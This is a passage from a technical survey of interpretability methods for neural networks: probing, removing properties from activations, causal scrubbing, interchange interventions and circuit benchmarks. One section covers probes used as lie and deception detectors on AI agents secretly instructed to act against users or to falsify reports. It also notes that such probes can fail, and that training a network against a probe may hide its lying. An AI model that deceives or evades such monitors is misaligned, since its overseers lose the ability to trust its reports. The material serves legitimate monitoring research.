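A high probe score is evidence for only the first of three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that activations represent a property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out the conditions: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Researchers often took a high score as evidence for two separate claims, that the network represented the property and that it relied on it.

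### Control tasks

Even that evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) note that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They invented control tasks to measure how much a probe was learning on its own.

Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from a language network called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels at random, and the word kept that label in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by working out which word it has been given and memorising the answer. They defined

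selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was almost as good at memorising arbitrary labels as at recognising parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy on the latter is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because that layer is closer to the raw words, which makes them easier to identify.

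*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. This is a good reason not to read much into the exact value of a selectivity score, but a weaker reason to doubt a comparison between two probes tested on the same control task.

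Even a selective probe does not show whether the network uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet in one such network a probe could tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. In a network of the same design that started from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61% (guessing would give 50%).

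### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly, by removing a property and measuring the change in behaviour. They studied BERT, a network that predicts words in a sentence. Their method starts with a linear probe for the property and deletes the part of each activation that the probe reads. For a probe with a single weight vector w, this means replacing h with

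h′ = h − ((w·h)/(w·w)) w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they deleted the same number of directions at random. Before any deletion, BERT's accuracy was as high as 94% because it could see the word it had to predict.

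| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
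| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing grammatical relations, the property with the lowest probe accuracy, had the largest effect. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and word prediction after removal was about 0.09.

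That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only six properties it would have had to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The number of deleted directions also ranged from 22 to 738, so Elazar and colleagues warn against ranking the properties by importance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use what a probe can decode, since one clear counterexample is enough to show this.

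How much a network uses a property depends on the task. When the word to be predicted was hidden, BERT's accuracy was about 58% before anything was deleted, and deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered it by roughly one point. In this setting, part of speech, sorted into twelve classes, mattered most around the third of BERT's twelve layers and again at the last, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end. Comparing probe scores to find the important layers would therefore have missed the third.

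### How a property can be readable but unused

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, a and b, and later layers use only a. Both indicate some property z, but a contains noise with variance 1 and b contains noise with variance 0.01. The best linear probe for z weights each number in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so b gets 100 times the weight of a. The probe will be very accurate, but deleting its direction from the activation will hardly affect the output, because this removes nearly all of b and changes a by only about 1% of b. Like the rash in the factory example, b is an excellent indicator with no effect on the outcome.

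A probe can also succeed by reading information that the network uses but that only correlates with the property. The subject of an English sentence usually comes early, so a probe for subjects might rely on word position. If the network needs word position, deleting what the probe reads will damage the network's predictions, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network needed information about the subject.

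Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula for how much a direction matters. Suppose someone adds a small vector v to an activation. The resulting change in the total probability of next words that express a given concept is approximately

SD(Jv) × SD(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a small change in the activation into changes in the network's scores for all possible next words. The vector r has a 1 for each word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The standard deviations and the correlation weight each possible next word by its current probability.

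The first factor is close to zero if later layers do not use the direction. The second is close to zero if the concept's words have almost no chance of coming next. The third can be negative, in which case pushing towards a concept makes it less likely. In four language networks, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions (the median for each network), about 1% of those available, and these directions changed with the context. A network could therefore encode a great deal of information that a probe can read but that hardly affects the next word.

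### How removal can mislead

In the two-number example, a second round of deletion would find and remove *a* too, along with any other information it carried. The network might then fail because it had lost that other information, and a researcher would wrongly attribute the failure to the loss of *z*.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of the BERT experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that this was a serious problem. They compared the original method with mean projection, which deletes only one direction per class, given by the difference between the average activation for that class and the average for the others.

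| Property | Original method (%) | As many random directions (%) | Mean projection (%) | As many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

The figures are BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each deletion. For two of the three properties, the original method lowered accuracy less than random deletion did, so it gave no evidence that BERT used them. Mean projection provided that evidence, since random deletion on the same scale had almost no effect.

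The estimated effect was much smaller, however. Deleting grammatical relations lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the original study, but by 15 with mean projection and only 7 with LEACE, another precise method. These experiments provide much stronger support for the claim that BERT uses grammatical relations than for any estimate of how much it uses them.

Removal can also be too weak, because the original method deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. After Elazar and colleagues deleted twelve-class part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A small change in behaviour after removal therefore does not prove that the network did not use the property.

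*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines two measures of an intervention into one score, 2CS/(C + S), where C is how completely the intervention removes its target and S is how well it preserves everything else. An intervention that changes nothing scores 0 because it removes none of its target, even though it preserves everything else.

### Probes as detectors

A nurse can use the rash to tell which workers are ill, and a developer can use a probe to tell when a network is lying. Neither needs to know what causes what, as long as the indicator keeps working on new cases.

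Google already uses probes in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Because Gemini computes the activations anyway, a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using another language model to check each request, with comparable accuracy. The main difficulty was new kinds of input. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed how they combined the scores for individual words. Attackers who adapt to the defences remain a problem.

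In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on up to about 153,000 conversations, labelled by whether the network's last reply contradicted something it had evidence for. They then tested the probes on agents (networks that carry out tasks with software tools) secretly instructed to do something the user had not asked for. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best monitors that read the agents' visible actions. This is strong evidence of predictive fit, because the test differed so much from the training data.

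A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of innocent turns, it caught 57% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 19%. At the 2% threshold, an honest agent that took 50 turns would set off one false alarm on average. This probe also shows that a detector can work without measuring the mechanism that produced the deception. Gemini produced the runs, but the activations came from a different network, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed a replay of the text.

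Probes can fail badly when the test data lack a correlation that makes detection easier. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested earlier lie and deception probes on networks playing characters such as a flat-earther. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama network, most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers came with instructions to play a character and the true ones did not, so a probe could score well by detecting the instructions. When they put true and false answers after the same instructions, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, well below chance.

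Another probe stayed at 0.90 but scored 0.03 on a test in which the true answer broke a formatting rule and the false one obeyed it. It had apparently learned to detect obedience, which usually coincided with truth in its training data. A new probe whose training included instructions to answer falsely scored 0.98 with the characters and 1.00 on the formatting test. Held-out examples from the same source would not have revealed the fault, so a safety team needs test data designed to break the likely correlations.

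A probe used to detect lying may also stop working if developers train the network to lower the probe's score. That training could make the network more honest, or it could remove the signal the probe detects while the network continues to lie.

### Probes as explanations

The claim that a network lies *because* of what a probe reads is causal, so it needs an intervention to support it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, a Google network they instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the network's answer was most sensitive.

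Deleting the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The gap between 27% and 6% is partly due to the researchers having chosen the shared features for their influence on the answer. When they chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were closer, at 12% and 8.5%. The features important only to the probe do seem to have some effect on the answers, but their weights in the probe are a poor guide to how much.

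Sometimes the better probe does find the more influential direction. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a network will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In one network, a direction with an AUROC of 0.778 passed their test, and deleting it reduced switches to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. Deleting a direction with an AUROC of 0.710 from another network had no detectable effect. They conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance, but they deleted directions in only three networks, and the margins of error overlap.

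*A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares many layers of speech-recognition networks. The rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of intervening there was 0.004 in one setting and 0.64 in another. Probe accuracy may thus be a reasonable way to choose where to intervene first, but it can't replace the intervention.

The best direction for detecting a concept may also differ from the best one for changing behaviour. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to directions that affect the output, detection accuracy fell by about 3%, but adding the probe directions to the activations was 17% to 118% more effective at making the network express the concept. A developer who only wants to detect the concept would do better with the ordinary probe.

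## Scoring explanations of networks by intervention

Amnesic probing can show that a network relies on a property, but not how the network uses it. To test a fuller explanation, researchers start with a hypothesis about the computation, replace some of the network's activations, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis implies. They have developed three main scores for such tests, which can be illustrated with a toy network that adds two-digit numbers.

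Let t be the sum of the two tens digits, and let c be the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 if they don't. The network works out the last digit of the answer separately. It stores the rest in an activation made of two numbers:

h₁ = 2t − c

h₂ = t + 2c

Later layers compute 0.2h₁ + 0.6h₂, which equals t + c, and put the result in front of the last digit. For 17 + 25, t is 3 and c is 1, so the activation is (5, 5). Later layers compute 0.2 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 and put the 4 in front of the last digit, 2, to give 42.

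### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published a method called causal scrubbing in 2022. A researcher first states which features of the input each part of the network depends on. Inputs that share those features should be interchangeable for that part, so the researcher replaces its activation with one from another input, chosen at random from those that share the features. The researcher does this throughout the network and then measures how much of the network's performance remains.

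Suppose a researcher believes the toy activation carries only c. The sums 17 + 25 and 36 + 48 both have a carry of 1, so swapping their activations should not change the answers. But the activation for 36 + 48 is (13, 9), from which later layers compute a tens digit of 8, so using it in the run on 17 + 25 makes the network answer 82 instead of 42. Accuracy would collapse over many such swaps, so the hypothesis is wrong. If the researcher instead believes the activation carries both t and c, only activations from sums that agree on both can be swapped, such as 17 + 25 and 18 + 24. Those swaps never change the answer, so the revised hypothesis gets a perfect score.

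A vague hypothesis can also get a perfect score. If every detail of every input is supposed to matter, no two inputs are interchangeable, so the researcher makes no swaps and the network's performance doesn't change. The score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many swaps the hypothesis allowed. The score is also an average, so swaps that improve performance on some inputs can hide swaps that reduce it on others.

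### Interchange interventions

Causal scrubbing mostly tests whether details that an explanation treats as irrelevant can change without affecting the network's behavior. Interchange intervention accuracy, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, tests whether changing something relevant has the effect the explanation predicts. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a place in the network that might hold one of its variables, then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher copies the activations at that place from the source run into the base run and compares the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same change. The accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the two answers agree.

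*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the procedure with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The proposed algorithm adds the tens digits and the carry. The carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source, so copying the source's carry into the base changes the algorithm's answer from 42 to 32. In the toy network, the source has t = 7 and c = 0, which gives an activation of (14, 7), and the result depends on what the researcher copies.

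| Copied from 30 + 47 | New activation | Later layers compute | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | (14, 5) | 5.8, rounded to 6 | 62 |
| Second number only | (5, 7) | 5.2, rounded to 5 | 52 |
| Both numbers | (14, 7) | 7 | 72 |
| Carry only | (6, 3) | 3 | 32 |

Only the last row matches the algorithm. To copy the carry alone, the researcher has to calculate it from both neurons' values, as c = (2h₂ − h₁)/5, change it from 1 to 0, and leave t = (2h₁ + h₂)/5 at 3. The carry is encoded along a particular direction in the space of the two neurons, not in either neuron alone.

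In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by keeping the network fixed and training a rotation of the activation until swaps along the chosen directions produce the answers the algorithm requires. The researcher then measures accuracy on pairs not used in training.

The theory behind this score is called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write its central condition as

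τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The map τ translates states of the network L into states of the algorithm H, and ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating the result give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. This is causal adequacy for a stated set of interventions. Some of these interventions change intermediate variables, so the condition is meant to capture the stronger sense of causal adequacy too.

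Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. No grouping of the neurons corresponded to this algorithm under intervention, but a correspondence appeared after the activations were rotated.

### Circuit faithfulness

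A circuit is a subset of a network's components and the connections between them. Circuit faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the network's *outputs* when a researcher removes everything else. In a common test, the network has to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a pear to". The correct next word is "Ann", and m is the amount by which the network's score for the correct name exceeds its score for the other one. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

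f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component removed. If m is 4 for the full network, 0 for the empty one and 3 for the circuit, f is 0.75.

The value of f can exceed 1 because some components make the correct answer less likely. A circuit without them might reach m = 5, so that f = 1.25. This is a success for a researcher looking for the parts that help with the task, but an error for one trying to explain everything the network does.

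Mueller and colleagues found that researchers often mixed up these two aims, so they use two measures. Both average over circuits of different sizes, where k is the proportion of the network's connections that the circuit includes:

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) means the circuits do the task better. A lower CMD (circuit–model distance) means they behave more like the full network, with 0 as the ideal.

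### How methods rank on MIB and RAVEL

MIB is a benchmark that uses these scores to compare methods for finding circuits and variables. It covers four language networks, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The benchmark fixes the source input for every example and scores submissions on a private test set, which uses new names in the name task.

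The best circuit-finding methods estimate the effect of each connection from the network's derivatives, which takes much less computation than swapping connections one at a time. The leading version had a CMD of 0.01 to 0.04 on the name task and up to 0.22 on the harder science questions. Random circuits scored about 0.7, which is close to the worst expected result. With the benchmark's circuit sizes, a method scores 0.75 if its circuits recover nothing until they include the whole network.

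Those numbers measure how closely a circuit matches the network's outputs, and a circuit might match them without being the mechanism the network uses. MIB checks this directly in one case, with a network trained to use a known circuit for the name task. On GPT-2, swapping every connection individually gave the best CMD for that task, at 0.02. On the known circuit, the same method separated true connections from false ones with an AUROC of 0.28, worse than a random ordering. A method that takes less compute had a poor CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2 but an AUROC of 0.78 on the known circuit. The networks differ, and the swapping method ran on fewer examples, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of score conflict. It is still a good reason to build more networks with known circuits.

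MIB's second track uses interchange intervention accuracy to compare methods for finding variables. It includes part of a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, which tests whether a method can isolate a single attribute of a thing from the others. A network that reads "Paris is in the continent of" should continue with "Europe". If the researcher copies only the continent from a sentence about Tokyo, the answer should become "Asia". After the same swap, the network should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Huang and colleagues call the success rate on the first kind of test Cause and on the second kind Iso, and they average them:

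Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

Copying the whole activation would ideally turn Paris into Tokyo in every respect, giving a Cause score of 100% and an Iso score of 0%. The average would be 50%, so a score near 50% on this test is a failure.

RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, but MIB uses only the cities. On RAVEL, Huang and colleagues found that a version of DAS trained on both aims at once did best. The table gives MIB's results for Llama 3.1. Each figure is the percentage of swaps with the right outcome, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

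| What the method swaps | Carry | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected neurons | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| Directions found by DAS | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |

DAS has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that uses the proposed algorithm to construct its directions. The others use it only to select from features they already have. It is more surprising that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons.

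The tests can also separate two variables that are easy to confuse. In a multiple-choice question, the network might first find the position of the right answer and then fetch its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, while the source question labels them W to Z and its second option is correct. Copying the position from the source to the base should produce "B", while copying the letter should produce "X". With DAS on Llama, swaps produced the predicted answer 94% of the time for the letter and 77% for the position, which is fairly good evidence for both steps.

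The evidence for a carry variable is much weaker. About three quarters of the test pairs require a different answer after the swap, so a swap that did nothing would score about 25%. Llama's best layer reached 65%, and Mueller and colleagues judged that Gemma, a Google network, did no better than chance. They suggest that the networks may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that a rotation cannot find.

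In a competition later that year, one team added a non-linear step to the training of DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that this raised the average on Llama from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries and from 63% to 72% for languages. It did not help with the carry, where the average was 53%, against 54% for ordinary DAS. Entrants also found better circuits, mostly by combining existing methods or discarding connections whose effects were inconsistent, but no method won overall. One method with a CMD of 0.01 for Llama on the name task scored 0.45 on the colour questions, where an older method did better, with 0.09.

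Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the network, and call for more controls. Higher scores on these benchmarks are therefore progress only if they measure how well a method finds variables in the network.

### What it means to remove a component

A circuit's score depends on how the researcher removes the rest of the network. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input and a later layer relies on that value. Setting the output to zero causes errors, so the component seems to belong in the circuit. Replacing the output with its average, or with its value on another input, changes nothing, so the component seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because the later layer needs the component's output, but that output carries no information about the input.

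In 2024, Joseph Miller and colleagues examined circuits published by other researchers and found that the circuits' faithfulness scores were very sensitive to apparently minor choices in how components are removed. They concluded that these scores reflect the researcher's method as well as the circuit, and that the removal method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform.

In the name task, if the source sentence has Ann and Ben in exchanged roles, components that only recognise that the sentence contains those names behave the same in both runs, so leaving them out of the circuit does not lower its score. If the source has entirely different names, these components matter, because the circuit must now rank Ann above a name that is not in the original sentence.

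MIB addresses this by fixing the source inputs, which makes scores comparable but doesn't make that choice correct. The choice had a large effect in MIB's own results. Mueller and colleagues ran one circuit-finding method with two ways of removing components, replacing their activations either with those from the source inputs or with averages. They then evaluated both sets of circuits using source activations. On GPT-2, the CMD was 0.03 for circuits found with source activations and 0.29 for those found with averages. A researcher who reports only one of these numbers should at least state what it measures.

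### Patching a pathway that is normally dormant

Interchange interventions can mislead in a different way. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in which swapping activations along a direction changes the output as predicted, even though the network does not ordinarily use that direction to produce the output.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is −1 for one kind of input and +1 for the other, but later layers don't use it. Changing b would change the output, but b is 0 for every ordinary input. If both runs use ordinary inputs, copying either number alone from the source run doesn't change the output.

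Now the researcher copies the component along the diagonal between them, the direction (1, 1). The base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), so the swap turns the base into (0, 1). The change in a has no effect, but the change in b from 0 to 1 changes the output. An automatic search for directions that control the output could easily choose this diagonal. The researcher would then believe that the network uses the difference between the two kinds of input, when the patch actually sent that difference through a normally dormant pathway.

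Makelov and colleagues gave examples from the name task and factual recall. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, replied in 2024. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) summarises one of their arguments as the claim that the explanation still lets people predict and control the network. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports another, that a genuine representation may well lie partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a patch that uses such directions is not automatically false.

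The second argument is sound, so finding an ignored direction in the patch is not enough to diagnose an illusion. The first is sound only if the aim is control. An explanation that predicts the results of these particular patches is causally adequate in the weaker sense, but the network may not use the same mechanism when it is not patched.

### The carry that Llama did not need

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found a related problem that does not require a dormant direction. A search can combine two unrelated directions in the network, one that distinguishes two kinds of input and one that controls some output, into what the paper calls a parasite feature.

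In their clearest example, which is deliberately absurd, they looked for a variable in a small language network that makes a verb singular if the subject is a man and plural if it is a woman. English has no such rule, and the network did not follow one. But the network does encode the subject's gender, and it has a direction that makes verbs plural. A map joining the two gave strong control over the verb, even on sentences the search had not used.

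The maps in this experiment were only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. A rotation must read and write along the same direction. If the researcher may also stretch and slant two of the rotated coordinates, the map can read along one direction and write mostly along another. In the previous example, it can measure the difference in a and add ten times that difference to b. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such an invertible linear map exists whenever the two kinds of input form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along the first direction and the second direction reliably controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

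They then turned to the carry in Llama 3.1, on which the methods in MIB had failed. Their slightly more flexible map found a variable that controlled the tens digit well. On a leaderboard, this would look like the breakthrough Mueller and colleagues had hoped for. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the map used, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. In the toy network, by contrast, fixing the carry at 0 would make every sum with a carry wrong.

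Networks can compensate for a deleted part, so this test doesn't prove that Llama never uses those dimensions. A second result strengthens the case, because the same information about the carry could also be joined to directions that changed the answer by amounts other than 10. No sensible method of addition contains a carry worth 7, so the ease of finding such variables suggests that the search was creating the connection. Llama may add in some other way. One group of researchers has described its arithmetic as a bag of heuristics, and another has argued that language networks use trigonometry.

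### Maps that do the work themselves

If slightly more flexible maps can create a false variable, completely unrestricted ones can create almost any. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that every algorithm for a task matches every network under interchange interventions, provided that five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
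- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be divided among the algorithm's variables in an order that fits the order of the computation.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can assign each activation the value that the algorithm's variable should have for that input. After the swap, it can return an activation that makes the network produce the required answer. The map carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve its input and be capable of producing the answer.

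The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues ran the name task on untrained language networks, whose 31 million to 410 million parameters were still random numbers. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order in both halves of the sentence. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100%.

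They also tracked the largest network as it trained. It began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start. The accuracy of a linear map rose along with the network's performance and approached 100% only at the end. In a separate experiment on the task with two pairs of objects, the accuracy of linear maps fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to indicate where the network had used up the intermediate results. Non-linear maps had nearly perfect accuracy at every layer, so they gave no such indication.

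The search failed for an algorithm that copied the first object and computed the answer from it. Accuracy stayed around 50% with every map tried. Further tests suggest that the kind of map used was too small for this algorithm. Training may fail to find a suitable map even when a theorem guarantees that one exists.

They call the resulting choice a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is not evidence for the explanation. Probes had the same problem a few years earlier, when a large enough probe could memorise random labels, and replacing correlation with intervention has not solved it.

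### Many explanations of one small network

Even with much simpler maps, several explanations may pass. In the toy network, swapping the carry gives the right answers, and so does swapping the total t + c. These two explanations are compatible, since the network could be described correctly at either level of detail. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that contradict each other.

They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of simple logical steps. They also proposed two different algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables with perfect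 interchange intervention accuracy. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match.

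The large totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. A circuit with one extra, harmless connection counts as a different circuit, and XOR has only four inputs on which a false explanation could fail. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, as one would expect if the network then had less spare capacity, but more than one remained. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

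The finding about algorithms is harder to dismiss, because the two algorithms take different intermediate steps and both passed the strictest test available. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related point about the theory, which is that agreement under corresponding interventions does not establish where in the network each variable is represented. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the explanations form an equivalence class until someone finds an intervention that tells them apart.

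### Restricting the maps

Geiger and colleagues accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which maps researchers allow, and they think the choice of maps should depend on what the explanation is for. Linear maps have a practical justification, because later parts of a network can easily read information that is stored linearly. They also had a good record, since as of 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable that a large pretrained language network stored non-linearly. Small networks trained on special tasks do store some variables that way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues disagree about the evidence and think there are strong cases of non-linear storage.

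An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why the form of the map is hard to settle. In the task with two pairs of objects, a system could check whether the first pair matches and then compute the final answer directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair separately. A researcher can nevertheless define a new variable that is 1 whenever the first check and the final answer agree. This variable always equals the missing check on the second pair, so under the new description the system follows the two-step algorithm.

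But to change the first check in the redescribed system without changing the second, the researcher has to replace the rule by which the system computes its answer, not just set a value. This seems a reasonable ground for preferring maps under which an intervention on a variable is a simple change to the activations. Such a preference excludes lookup tables, but it would allow the gender rule for verbs, which used a linear map and simple changes.

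### Testing on new inputs and new interventions

Lookup-table maps fail when the inputs are sufficiently new. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy on the name task was low. RAVEL includes tests of this kind. One uses cities or people that the method has not seen, and another uses new sentences about familiar ones. High accuracy without such a test shows very little about the network.

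Testing on new inputs does not expose a parasite feature, however, because the network does encode gender and does have a direction that controls verbs, so the joined variable works as well on new sentences as on old ones. The researcher needs a different intervention, such as deleting the variable to see whether ordinary performance suffers. Checking where ordinary inputs lie also helps. In a genuine case, verb agreement with singular and plural subjects, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region that produces plural verbs. In the parasitic cases, the two groups of inputs lay side by side in a region where the variable made no difference, and only the patch moved them out of it.

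A new intervention, the masks, also distinguished between the two toxicologists' theories. A researcher can run thousands of interventions on a network in an afternoon, but still has to think of one for which the rival explanations predict different results.

### Simplicity and other virtues

When no available intervention separates two explanations, researchers can still compare them on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin *Evaluating Explanations* with a case in which two groups studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. Their Explanatory Virtues Framework collects the properties that philosophers of science have regarded as signs of a true theory. These include accuracy on the data used to build the explanation, success on later data (which they call fruitfulness), simplicity, the ability to unify separate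 observations, and an appeal to general laws.

One of the virtues bears directly on lookup-table maps. The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can adjust it to fit awkward new facts without making it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this with the function

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) measures the complexity of the explanation E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it increases the value.

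Suppose a simple linear explanation takes 100 bits to write down and its mistakes on a thousand test swaps add 50 bits, giving it a value of −150. A lookup table makes no mistakes but needs 2,000 bits to store its entries, so its value is −2,000. The lookup table would score higher on interchange intervention accuracy alone. The comparison is fair only if complexity includes both the map and the algorithm, because a lookup-table map can make a very short algorithm appear to fit.

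Simplicity can decide between explanations less often than this example suggests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation assumes, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity could have identified a single explanation of their XOR networks, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different circuit because it has one more neuron.

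A trained network also may not be simple. Researchers looked for the carry algorithm in Llama because it is short, familiar and easy to state. If Llama instead adds with a collection of overlapping heuristics, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong explanation unless the data were good enough to outweigh it.

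## Variance explained as a score for sparse autoencoders

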